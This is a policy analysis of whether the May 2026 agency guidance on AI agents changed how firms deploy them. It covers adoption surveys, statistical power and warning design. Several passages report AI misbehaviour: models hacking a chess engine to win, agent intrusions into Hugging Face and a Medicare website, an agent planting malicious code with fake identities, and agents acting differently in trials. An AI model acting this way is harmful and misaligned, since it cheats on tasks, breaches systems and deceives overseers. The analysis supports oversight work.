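Firms may still have followed the guidance. A firm could keep its agents to low-risk tasks while giving every employee a chatbot, or leave its use of AI unchanged and tighten its agents' access. To detect either response, researchers would need data on what firms let agents do, from both before and after May 2026, and some way to rule out other causes. The main official surveys track adoption instead, and none of those discussed here measures the effect of the guidance.

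### American AI use before and after May

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is well suited to a before-and-after comparison because it produces a new figure every two weeks. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the survey goes to 200,000 businesses at a time and that each business answers once every twelve weeks. For most of the past year, the Bureau asked each business whether it had used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks.

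Researchers often analyse such data as an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to the figures from before an event and extend it past the event, as an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A simple version is

Y = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

Here Y is the share of firms using AI at time t, a is the starting level, and b is the growth rate before the event. T is the date of the event, and D is 0 before that date and 1 after. The event's apparent effect is a sudden jump (c), a change in the growth rate (d), or both.

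AI use grew by about 0.23 percentage points every two weeks in the 12 readings before the guidance, and by about 0.42 points in the 11 readings from mid-May to early October. There was almost no jump between the two periods. These calculations leave out the two weeks to 3 May, when the guidance was published.

| Two weeks ending | Firms using AI | Earlier trend, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2026 | 19.8% | – |
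| 17 May 2026 | 20.6% | 20.1% |
| 12 July 2026 | 21.5% | 21.0% |
| 23 August 2026 | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | 22.3% |

Taken literally, the model implies that a warning about AI agents added 2.3 points to AI use in five months. That is hard to believe, even though the same agencies were also encouraging organisations to use AI for defence. The trend's projection for October is uncertain by about 1.5 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The choice of a straight line doesn't explain much of it either, since compound growth at the earlier rate would have reached only about 22.7%. Something else probably sped up adoption over the summer, which would have hidden any slight slowing caused by the guidance.

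Firms' own forecasts are another estimate of what AI use would have been without the guidance. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in early April that over 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of the year, and at the end of June 21.7% were using it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to early May expected to use AI within six months. By October, actual use was above 23%. Firms made nearly all of these forecasts before they could have read the guidance, so there is no sign that it made them cut back overall. But they also made them before knowing which new AI products would come out over the summer.

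Health care businesses handle a lot of sensitive information, so advice to keep agents to non-sensitive tasks should restrain them more than most. Kent Applied found that their lead over all US businesses in AI use narrowed from 2.9 points in the winter to 1.8 points between July and October, but most of that narrowing happened before the guidance came out. The same data show that the lead had already fallen to 2.0 points in the 12 weeks to 19 April.

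Large firms are also useful to watch because they are the most likely to have staff who read official advice. Willison's averages over six surveys show AI use at firms with at least 250 employees rising from around 30% in February to 40.7% in early October, so the guidance did not stop AI use at these firms from growing.

### When the survey changes

An interrupted time series is unreliable when the measurement method changes near the event. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then switched to a broader question that also covers tasks like drafting emails. Around 12% of the largest firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and around 30% said yes to the new one by February. Most of that rise probably came from the new wording, so joining the two series would make AI use appear to jump just before the guidance.

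The U.S. Census Bureau also collected no data during the federal shutdown from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. It therefore has less than six months of comparable data from before the guidance, too little to show whether adoption has a seasonal pattern.

The Bureau also draws a new sample of businesses every year. The last sample ended on 26 July 2026, and most of the summer's acceleration came after that. AI use grew by about 0.29 points every two weeks in the five readings between the guidance and the change of sample, only slightly faster than before. It grew by 0.54 points every two weeks in the next six. A new sample would be more likely to cause a single jump than faster growth, and there was no jump, so the acceleration is probably real. But it began more than two months after the guidance, which is another reason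 to look for a different cause.

In October the Bureau changed the wording again because of an executive order. It now asks whether businesses use "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. The reported share fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%. Because the small dip coincided with the new wording, it is not evidence that firms changed what they did or that official warnings had a delayed effect.

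### Other reasons for a change

A survey in late 2026 might find that more companies require a person to approve their agents' payments than did in April. The guidance could be the cause, but so could several other things that happened, or may have happened, in the same months.

New models may explain some of the changes in deployment since the advisories. A more capable model gives a company a reason to entrust it with more valuable work, against the agencies' advice, but it can also worry the security team into adding controls. The same release could therefore make compliance look worse on one part of the guidance and better on another.

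Suppliers can change thousands of customers' settings in a day. If the maker of a popular agent began to require approval for payments by default, most customers would probably leave the requirement on. Similarly, in the experiment by Utz and colleagues, an apparent update by Twitter fixed many websites at once. If a supplier changed its default because of the guidance, the guidance would have had an effect, but researchers would have to ask the supplier why it made the change.

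Insurers could produce a more gradual change. In DSIT's cyber security survey, 47% of British businesses had some form of cyber insurance. If insurers started asking about AI agents at renewal, insured companies would add controls at different times over the following year. In an interrupted time series, this would appear as faster growth with no jump, but so would advice spreading slowly from company to company. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether controls appeared around each company's renewal date, and whether uninsured companies added them too.

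Rules that bind only some organisations are easier to account for, because researchers can exclude those organisations. Australian federal departments, for instance, may still have been implementing the new AI rules in the government's Information Security Manual after May, so a study of the guidance's effect in Australia would do better to focus on private companies that the manual doesn't bind.

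The incidents of 2026 are probably the hardest alternative explanation for changes in AI deployment to rule out. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models became public in July, and the Australian authorities learned of the Medicare incident in September. A manager who restricted an agent in October may have been responding to either incident, and may never have heard of the guidance.

The Australian Signals Directorate also repeated some of its advice in its notice about the July test. The response to that notice would be hard to measure for the same reason as with CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, where the official listing and the news of an attack often arrive together. The May guidance is easier to study because it came out almost three months before the notice. If controls spread mainly in May and June, the guidance would be a plausible cause, but if they spread mainly in August,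 the incidents would be a more likely one. An annual survey can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would need at least monthly data.

### British surveys and the problem of dates

On 18 November 2026, Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reported that AI adoption among UK businesses had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. The figures come from the government's second AI adoption survey, which covered 3,503 businesses. Its interviews ran from 7 January to 21 April (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026) and ended ten days before the guidance came out. The increase is therefore not evidence that businesses adopted AI in spite of the guidance, although it was reported afterwards.

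The earlier figure of 16% comes from a survey of 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, according to Technopolis Group, which helped carry it out. The doubling therefore came before the guidance, and mainly shows how fast AI use was already growing.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces Britain's official statistics, surveys businesses more often. According to its *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), about 25% of businesses of all sizes used some form of AI in late December 2025. In the second half of June 2026, the ONS found that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees did so, and 35% of larger ones. The figure for all businesses must lie between those two, so it rose by at least three points in six months, four of which came before the guidance.

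Other surveys give far higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

| Source | Who and when | What counted as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US firms with employees, two weeks to 4 October 2026 | Any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
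| ONS | UK businesses with at least ten employees, 15–28 June 2026 | At least one technology from a list | 35% |
| Ramp | More than 85,000 US businesses, September 2026 | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, published February 2026 | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 4 May–8 June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

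The differences come largely from who answered. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while most firms in the Census Bureau's survey are small. The 69% from before the guidance and the nearly 90% from just after it come from surveys that reached different people, so the gap of about 20 points is not evidence that adoption rose that much in a few months. Showing a change would require asking the same kind of firm the same question repeatedly.

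### Whether firms use AI more carefully

ONS acknowledges that its headline measure of adoption does not distinguish light use from AI built into a firm's operations. It says it is exploring how to measure "agentic workflows", in which agents carry out parts of a business process. The Census Bureau's question lists "virtual agents" as an example of AI, but that term also covers a simple chat window on a shop's website.

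Agents were rare when the British government first asked about them, in its 2025 survey. They were the least used AI technology, while 85% of businesses with AI used it to process or generate text. If only a few firms had agents a year before the guidance, many of those that have them now acquired them around the time the agencies were writing it or afterwards. For those firms, the useful question is whether they started with tighter controls than they would have chosen without the guidance, but surveys can't be used to measure controls on an agent that a firm didn't yet have.

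Most firms that use AI still seem to use it for a limited range of work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 57% of American firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In Britain, ONS found that only 10% of businesses that had at least ten employees and used AI were using it extensively in June 2026. ONS first asked about the extent of use that month, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. Firms with limited use may look as if they are following the agencies' advice to start small when they have simply found few uses for AI.

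Better baselines exist for safeguards, though they cover AI in general. Between August and December 2025, DSIT's interviewers asked British businesses whether they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI. Of the 31% of businesses that were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, 24% had them, which is about 7% of all businesses. DSIT published these results on 30 April 2026, the day before the guidance came out. If the next edition of the survey repeats the question, its result can be compared with the 24%.

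An increase would still be hard to interpret, because a rule against pasting customers' details into a chatbot would presumably count as a practice for managing AI risks but wouldn't restrict an agent that pays suppliers. Written policies may not cover such agents either. The *UK business data survey 2026* (2026), conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, found that 17% of businesses with AI had no policy on it and 56% of large businesses had a written one. These figures don't show whether the policies mention agents.

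Human oversight looks much more common. In DSIT's early 2025 survey, *AI Adoption Research*, 84% of businesses using AI applied at least some human input or checking. But glancing at an email draft before sending it counts, while the agencies recommend that a person approve an agent's high-impact actions beforehand. The figure is also already so high that it has little room to rise. The 2026 edition repeated the questions about usage policies and human oversight, but all of its interviews took place before the guidance, so a third round would be the first chance to detect a change.

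DSIT's figures on ordinary security give some idea of how prepared firms were to control agents. 73% of businesses restricted administrator rights, but only 30% monitored what users did. A company that doesn't monitor what its users do probably doesn't keep a good record of its agents' actions either. More companies may therefore be ready to follow the advice on access than the advice on logging.

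Managers may also not know about much of the AI use they are supposed to control. The ONS found that 55% of workers in Great Britain used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. The comparison is rough, because the first figure includes people who use AI only for a course and the second excludes the smallest firms. Even so, some employees almost certainly use AI that their employers didn't report. Larger businesses were also more likely than smaller ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI.

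Internet scans could avoid some of these problems. A researcher could count the AI servers and agent control pages that anyone can open each week, without relying on what managers know or admit. These counts would suit an interrupted time series, but they would not show what agents behind a secure login do.

### Who has heard of the guidance

The guidance has at least circulated outside the security industry. In a news item titled *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*, the chartered accountants' body ICAEW told members it was a useful resource for organisations that want to adopt agents "in a considered way". Accountants are a relevant audience because many of them decide how a company approves payments. But the news item doesn't show how many members read the guidance or changed what their agents may do. ICAEW also presented the guidance as help with adopting agents,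 so a reader could easily miss its recommendation to keep agents away from important work.

DSIT's survey gives a rough idea of how well known official advice becomes. When interviewers named a government initiative, 30% of businesses recognised Cyber Aware, a campaign on basic online security, 22% recognised the Software Security Code of Practice, and 16% recognised the Cyber Governance Code of Practice. None of the five initiatives in DSIT's summary is specifically about AI. A long document about agents is unlikely to have become much better known than these within a few months.

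Stronger evidence would come from an organisation that changed its policy and cited the guidance as a reason. The most convincing record would be dated soon after 1 May and describe what the organisation had planned and what it did instead. For example, board minutes might record that a retailer had intended to let an agent issue refunds, but limited it to drafting them after its security officer presented the guidance. A new AI policy that only lists the guidance among its references would be much weaker evidence, because companies often look for an official document to support what they have already decided. Even several convincing cases would show only that the guidance can change what organisations do, since companies that read it and changed nothing rarely write that down.

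### How large an effect a survey could detect

An ordinary business survey could easily miss a real effect. Suppose 20% of firms use AI agents, and researchers survey 1,000 firms before the guidance and a different 1,000 afterwards. Both results will differ somewhat from the true share by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance variation in the difference between the two surveys, is

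√(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 3.5 points. A true change of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time, since chance would push the measured difference below the line as often as above it. To detect a change four times in five, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5 points.

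A fall of 5 points, from 20% to 15%, would mean that a quarter of the firms with agents had given them up. If one in ten gave them up because of the guidance, which would be a large effect for voluntary advice, the share would fall from 20% to 18%. Two surveys of 1,000 firms each would detect that fall only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would require roughly 6,300 firms in each survey.

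Changes in how firms use agents are even harder to detect, because only about 200 of the 1,000 firms have any. Suppose half of those 200 limit their agents' access to what the task requires. The standard error of a change in that share would be 5 percentage points, so the share would have to rise from 50% to about 64% for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the change.

DSIT's figures suggest that the real effect could be much smaller. Awareness of the Cyber Governance Code was 16%, and 38% of businesses that recalled official advice said they had changed something because of it. If the same rates apply to this guidance, about 6% of firms with agents would respond to it. Even if all of them tightened their agents' access, the share with limited access would rise only from 50% to 56%. The two surveys would fail to detect a rise of that size more than three-quarters of the time.

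The next edition of DSIT's survey will have a milder version of this problem. If about 650 of its respondents are using or considering AI, as the latest percentages imply, the share of them with practices for managing AI risks would have to rise from 24% to about 31% for the survey to have a good chance of detecting the change. Weighting the answers to represent all businesses would raise that threshold.

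Official surveys are larger and could detect much smaller changes. ONS received 38,637 responses in June 2026. If two rounds of that size included a question about agents, a change of about 0.6 percentage points could be statistically significant, although weighting would raise that threshold. Even then, the figures would not show whether the guidance, a supplier's new default or the news about OpenAI caused the change. Because ONS is only now exploring how to measure agents, its first figures will describe firms that have already had months to read the advice.

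## How to warn organisations about AI risks

Nobody can yet tell from adoption surveys whether the May guidance changed how companies use AI agents. But agencies planning their next warning can learn from experiments on messages about AI and from what made other security warnings effective.

### Experiments on messages about AI

The most relevant research, *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020), tested how arguments about AI affect managers. It included two studies, each with about 500 Americans who had management experience. Participants read two business cases, one about using AI to hire staff and one about using it to decide on loans, and recommended whether the company should adopt it. In both cases, the AI produced unequal results for different groups, though less unequal than the existing process.

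Between the two cases in the first study, a third of the managers read an article arguing that AI can never be fully free of bias and should be avoided. Another third read an article arguing that biased AI may still be fairer than people, and the rest read nothing. The first article lowered managers' willingness to recommend the AI by 0.28 standard deviations, and the second raised it by 0.19. If attitudes follow a bell curve and half of managers would otherwise favour adoption, the first article would lower that share to about 39% and the second would raise it to about 58%.

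A short text can therefore change what managers recommend about AI, even when following it means rejecting a useful tool. This result is more encouraging for the agencies than most of the evidence from patching. But the companies were imaginary, so the managers lost nothing by turning the AI down. A manager whose AI agent brings in £200,000 a year would probably be harder to persuade.

Managers who had read the discouraging article also thought lawsuits were more likely, which fits the finding that website owners respond to a real legal duty. There was some evidence that these managers were less interested in how the existing process performed. Any warning about AI could have the same effect, and a manager might then replace a flawed agent with something worse. An agency could reduce this risk by telling managers to compare the agent's mistakes with those of the staff or software that would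 replace it.

In the second study, managers read an expert's report for or against the AI. Some got a version that repeated its claims in mathematical notation, was typeset like a scientific paper, and was credited to a physicist instead of a sociologist. Compared with the plain report, this version raised support for adoption by 0.27 standard deviations when the expert favoured the AI and lowered it by 0.21 when the expert opposed it. An agency could probably make its advice more persuasive in the same way, but this would work equally well for bad advice.

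Cyber agencies often present AI as both a threat and an opportunity. In the first study, arguments for and against AI moved managers in opposite directions by roughly similar amounts. The researchers didn't test the arguments together, but a notice that contains both may have little net effect on many managers.

Experiments with the public have mostly compared messages about near-term harms with messages about catastrophic ones. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi surveyed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its current harms, such as bias, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

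The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about current harms. In one of the three surveys, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of current harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect disappeared in a larger survey a few weeks later. An agency can therefore probably mention severe risks without making individual readers less concerned about everyday ones. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result leaves open how such messages affect institutions' agendas and funding. A board with limited time to discuss AI might well spend it on the more dramatic risk.

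Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and struggle with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives, but they didn't test these explanations. The study only compared the messages with one another, so it cannot show how many people would act on even the best one.

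The results suggest that agencies should describe harm that the reader's own organisation could suffer and prevent, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. A message about children is itself of little use to a company deciding what its AI purchasing agent may do.

A concrete case can also distract from the wider problem. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI to create personalised stories about the consequences of a policy. In a study about science funding, 13% of the responses about the tool's failings said it drew attention to a personal predicament and away from the policy. The Australian notice about the gym carries a similar risk. A factory manager who reads about a lost place on a waiting list may conclude that the problem is trivial or only concerns gyms. The notice would be more useful to that manager if it added an example of the same behaviour in a factory, such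 as an agent that cancels another customer's order to meet a delivery target.

Almost all of this evidence concerns opinions. Hoes and Gilardi included petition signing as an outcome, but their article concentrates on people's ratings of AI's risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a survey to measure perceived risk, confidence and priorities among people interested enough to attend a Harvard book talk.

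One exception is a field experiment that Cowgill and colleagues cite from their earlier work, in which simple reminders about algorithmic bias were among the most effective ways to get engineers to make a hiring algorithm fairer. Those engineers could fix the problem themselves without giving up the algorithm, much like the website owners who switched on a privacy setting. None of these studies measured whether a real organisation restricted or withdrew an AI system after a warning.

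### Three official messages compared

The website experiments and patching records suggest that a warning could help lead to action by naming its recipient, specifying an action, setting a deadline, providing a way to check the result and stating a consequence for doing nothing. The evidence is weakest for deadlines, because the federal agencies that had to meet them also got extra help. The most effective letter in the Google Analytics experiment had at least four of these five features. It went to a particular owner, concerned one setting, pointed to a checking tool and mentioned a fine.

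The table applies the same list to three official messages about AI. The last column is based only on the alert's one-line official summary, so the alert itself may be more specific.

| Feature | May 2026 guidance on agents | Gym-booking notice | Summary of the misalignment alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | No: government, critical infrastructure and industry | No: everyone from families to government | No: Australian organisations |
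| Specific action | Partly: clear controls, but no definition of "low-risk" | Partly: human approval of agents' actions; scans and authentication for online services | No: refers to "mitigation advice" |
| Deadline | No | No | No |
| Way to check the result | Partly: evaluations and monitoring, but no pass mark | Partly: a new scan can show whether a website's flaws are gone, but there is no check for agents | No |
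| Consequence for inaction | No penalty; describes possible incidents | No penalty; describes one incident | No |

The agencies could not have added every missing feature, because a public notice can't name each company and a cyber agency can't fine a retailer for trusting its AI agent too much. But an agency can suggest non-binding deadlines. The Australian Signals Directorate came close to this in its July guidance on AI-enabled attacks, which groups recommended actions as immediate, short-term, medium-term or long-term.

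An agency could also write advice for people in a specific role that they can follow without having to decide what "low-risk" means. For example, it might send finance directors a one-page notice asking them to list, by the end of the quarter, every AI agent that can pay suppliers, and to require a named employee to approve each payment. The directors could then tell each agent to pay £1 to a test account and check that the payment waits for approval.

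Such a notice would leave out most of the May guidance, including risks that matter more to some companies than a mistaken payment. The agencies could keep the long document for specialists and publish several short notices for the people who make particular decisions. They would have to limit the number of notices, since each extra one may make the others harder to remember.

### How misalignment differs from a software flaw

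Installing a patch usually removes a software flaw. There may be no equivalent for AI misalignment. A supplier can retrain the model or block one kind of bad behaviour, but the model may find another way to reach the same goal. Shepparton News reports a test in which AI models had to beat a powerful chess engine and cheated by hacking their opponent. Fixing that hack would not necessarily stop a model from cheating in another way.

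The danger also depends on how a company uses the model. A model that takes shortcuts may do little harm when drafting emails, but could do a lot with access to the payment system. An advisory that listed affected versions, as advisories on software flaws do, would therefore alarm some companies unnecessarily and might reassure others that had given an unlisted model too much access.

It is also much harder for an organisation to find out whether it has the problem. A scanner can often recognise a vulnerable program from its version number, while misalignment shows up only in what an agent does, and perhaps rarely. If an agent misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, the chance that a trial of 200 tasks reveals nothing is

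0.999^200 ≈ 0.82

or 82%. The company would need a trial of about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the problem even once. After deployment, an agent that handles 500 tasks a day would misbehave about once every two days. These figures assume that somebody notices when the agent misbehaves and that it acts the same way in a trial as in real work, which the six agencies warn it may not.

The surest remedy is to avoid giving an agent the task, but then the company loses the benefit. It can often keep much of that benefit by limiting the damage the agent can do. For example, it could hold every payment for a day so that an employee can cancel it. This works whether the agent made a mistake, pursued the wrong goal or came under an attacker's control.

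A warning about misalignment is more likely to work if it focuses on what the agent can access and whether people can undo its actions. A company can check both without having to settle whether the model is misaligned.

### Suppliers, buyers, insurers and lawmakers

Governments can also get the same controls into place by persuading the companies that sell agents to make them safer by default. If about 6% of a supplier's 10,000 customers tightened their agents' access because of official advice, a rate based loosely on DSIT's survey, 600 would be better protected. If the supplier made its agent ask for approval before every payment, and 70% of customers left that setting on, 7,000 would be better protected. The 70% is only an assumption, but even at 20% the new default would protect more than three times as many customers as the advice.

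Suppliers have reasons to resist safer defaults. An agent that keeps asking for permission is less convenient, and a rival may sell one that doesn't. The customer also bears most of the loss from a mistaken payment. Suppliers also cannot know which of a customer's tasks are sensitive, so defaults can cover common dangers, such as payments and deletions, but not every decision in the May guidance.

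Buyers can demand safeguards before they sign a contract. Insurance Business' *ASD flags AI supply chain risks for Australian businesses* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends validating AI models before deployment, monitoring them continuously and keeping a full list of their software components. A buyer could make a supplier's help with all three a condition of purchase. Timing matters because the Dutch municipal staff had some influence when their organisations invited bids but little afterwards. A small shop has little bargaining power even at that stage, but it benefits if a supplier changes its standard product to satisfy governments and large companies, which have more.

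Insurance could weaken a company's own reason to reduce a risk, unless the insurer sets conditions. The company in the earlier example faces a 1% yearly risk of losing £2 million, and a control that halved this risk would cut its expected loss by £10,000 a year. If insurance covered £1.5 million of the loss, only £2,500 of that saving would go to the company and £7,500 would go to the insurer. The insurer would then have reason to require the control or charge more without it. A manager who might dismiss the loss as unlikely can't dismiss a higher premium that way, because it is a certain cost.

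Insurers would still have to know which controls work, and few can have a long record of claims involving AI agents. They would also depend on what companies report about themselves. Some firms would probably report that they require human approval even if one employee clicks through hundreds of requests. An insurer could get better evidence by asking for a sample of the approval log, though this would make the policy more expensive to sell.

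Binding rules can reach companies that ignore other warnings, but someone must be able to tell whether a company has broken them. An inspector could check a rule that a person must approve every payment above £10,000, but a rule that agents may do only low-risk work would lead to disputes about what counts as low-risk. US agencies' record on patching suggests that even a clear order produces only a modest improvement if it carries no penalties. A ban on a popular tool may also lead people to hide their use of it, as the rise in Italian searches for VPNs during the ChatGPT ban suggests.

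Safer defaults look like the best option for most small companies, because they work without anyone having to read or decide anything. But they cannot replace advice on which jobs to give an agent. Binding rules make most sense where an agent's mistakes would mainly harm people outside the organisation, for example at a hospital or an electricity company, because the organisation's own losses give it too little reason to be careful.

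### Advice that becomes a standard

An advisory can matter even if few companies act on it directly. If a company's AI agent deletes a client's records and the client sues, the client's lawyers could use the May guidance to argue that a careful company would have required human approval. Auditors might add that control to their checklists, and insurers to their questionnaires. Another company could then adopt the control without having heard of the guidance.

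The Australian Signals Directorate first published the Essential Eight, a list of basic security measures, as advice. iTnews reports that the government's protective security rules now require public bodies to reach the second level of the scheme's maturity scale for some of the measures, including patching. The national auditor has criticised agencies for falling short, which shows that official advice can become a standard that outsiders check, but also that some organisations still fail to meet it. In the Netherlands, the most serious official warnings also trigger a duty, because municipalities must deal with them within a week.

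Both examples concern public bodies. For private companies, the clearest precedent is the US Federal Trade Commission's threat of legal action over the Log4j software flaw, but the threat's effect is unclear.

So far, the evidence for AI is mostly that professional advisers are passing on official warnings. A&O Shearman summarised the May guidance for its clients in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. AICD told company directors on 22 May that "industry and boards must act now" in *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, managers expected more lawsuits after reading a critical article, which gives some reason to think that the prospect of legal trouble also affects decisions about AI. But no court ruling or insurance policy appears to have treated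 the May guidance as the standard yet.

Some of the guidance would be useful to a lawyer, because it is clear enough for a court to decide fairly easily whether a company had followed it. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guidance as calling for human approval "where the cost of error is high", as when an agent deletes critical records, and describing oversight and monitoring as "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites".

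The advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks would be a weaker basis for a legal claim. A company whose agent caused serious harm could say it had expanded the agent's role gradually, and cite A&O Shearman's description of the agencies' advice as a progressive approach. If the agencies want courts and auditors to use the limit as a standard, they will have to define it.

Researchers could check whether advisories influence organisations indirectly, through insurers, auditors and contracts, without waiting for lawsuits. Insurers' application forms, auditors' checklists and standard contracts are dated and change from year to year. If several of these documents began after May 2026 to require separate identities for AI agents and cited the guidance, that would be good evidence of an effect. Similar wording without a citation would be weaker evidence.

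### An early warning system for AI

Abigail Bradshaw of the Australian Signals Directorate said in a September speech that Australia lacked an early warning system for AI. According to Xinhua, she also called on intelligence and security agencies to work with AI companies to identify risks early. Four days before the speech, OpenAI had told the authorities about its agent's June intrusion into the Medicare website. A warning system could have helped other organisations during those months only if OpenAI had detected the intrusion and reported it sooner.

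An early warning could avoid some of the weaknesses of general advice. If a developer found that a new version of its agent sometimes deleted security logs to free up disk space, the agency could tell the organisations using that version to remove its permission to delete files. The warning would cover a known product and a specific change, which a technician could make and test within an hour. The agency could also suggest a date for restoring the permission, so customers wouldn't lose the agent's help permanently.

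An agency would find it harder to identify whom to warn about an AI agent than about a software flaw, because outside scans miss agents behind a company's login. The agency would probably have to send warnings through the supplier, which knows its customers. Some customers would get the agent as part of another company's product, so that company would have to pass the warning on.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has already notified people about an agent's behaviour. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that during an AISI test, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a software project and used fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, helped remove what the agent had left behind and worked with GitHub to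 notify affected users. A full warning system would also have to reach organisations that run similar agents, because they can restrict those agents.

AISI could act quickly because it was running the test itself. An AI company that discovers a problem in its own product may fear losing customers if it tells the government. Australia's planned regulator could penalise companies that are slow to report cyber incidents, but that rule might not cover strange behaviour that has not yet caused an incident. Companies would be more willing to report such behaviour if the agency kept their names confidential, but customers can't check whether they have an affected agent unless the warning names it.

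The agency would also have to decide how much evidence it needs before sending a warning. A single odd result in a laboratory may never recur in ordinary use, and several false alarms would give companies a reason to ignore the next message. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which has begun testing models according to Shepparton News, could try to reproduce the behaviour first, but that might take days or weeks while the agent keeps running. An early warning based on limited evidence would often be worth sending if it recommended a minor, temporary step such as removing one permission, but a recommendation to switch off an agent that a business depends on would need much stronger evidence.
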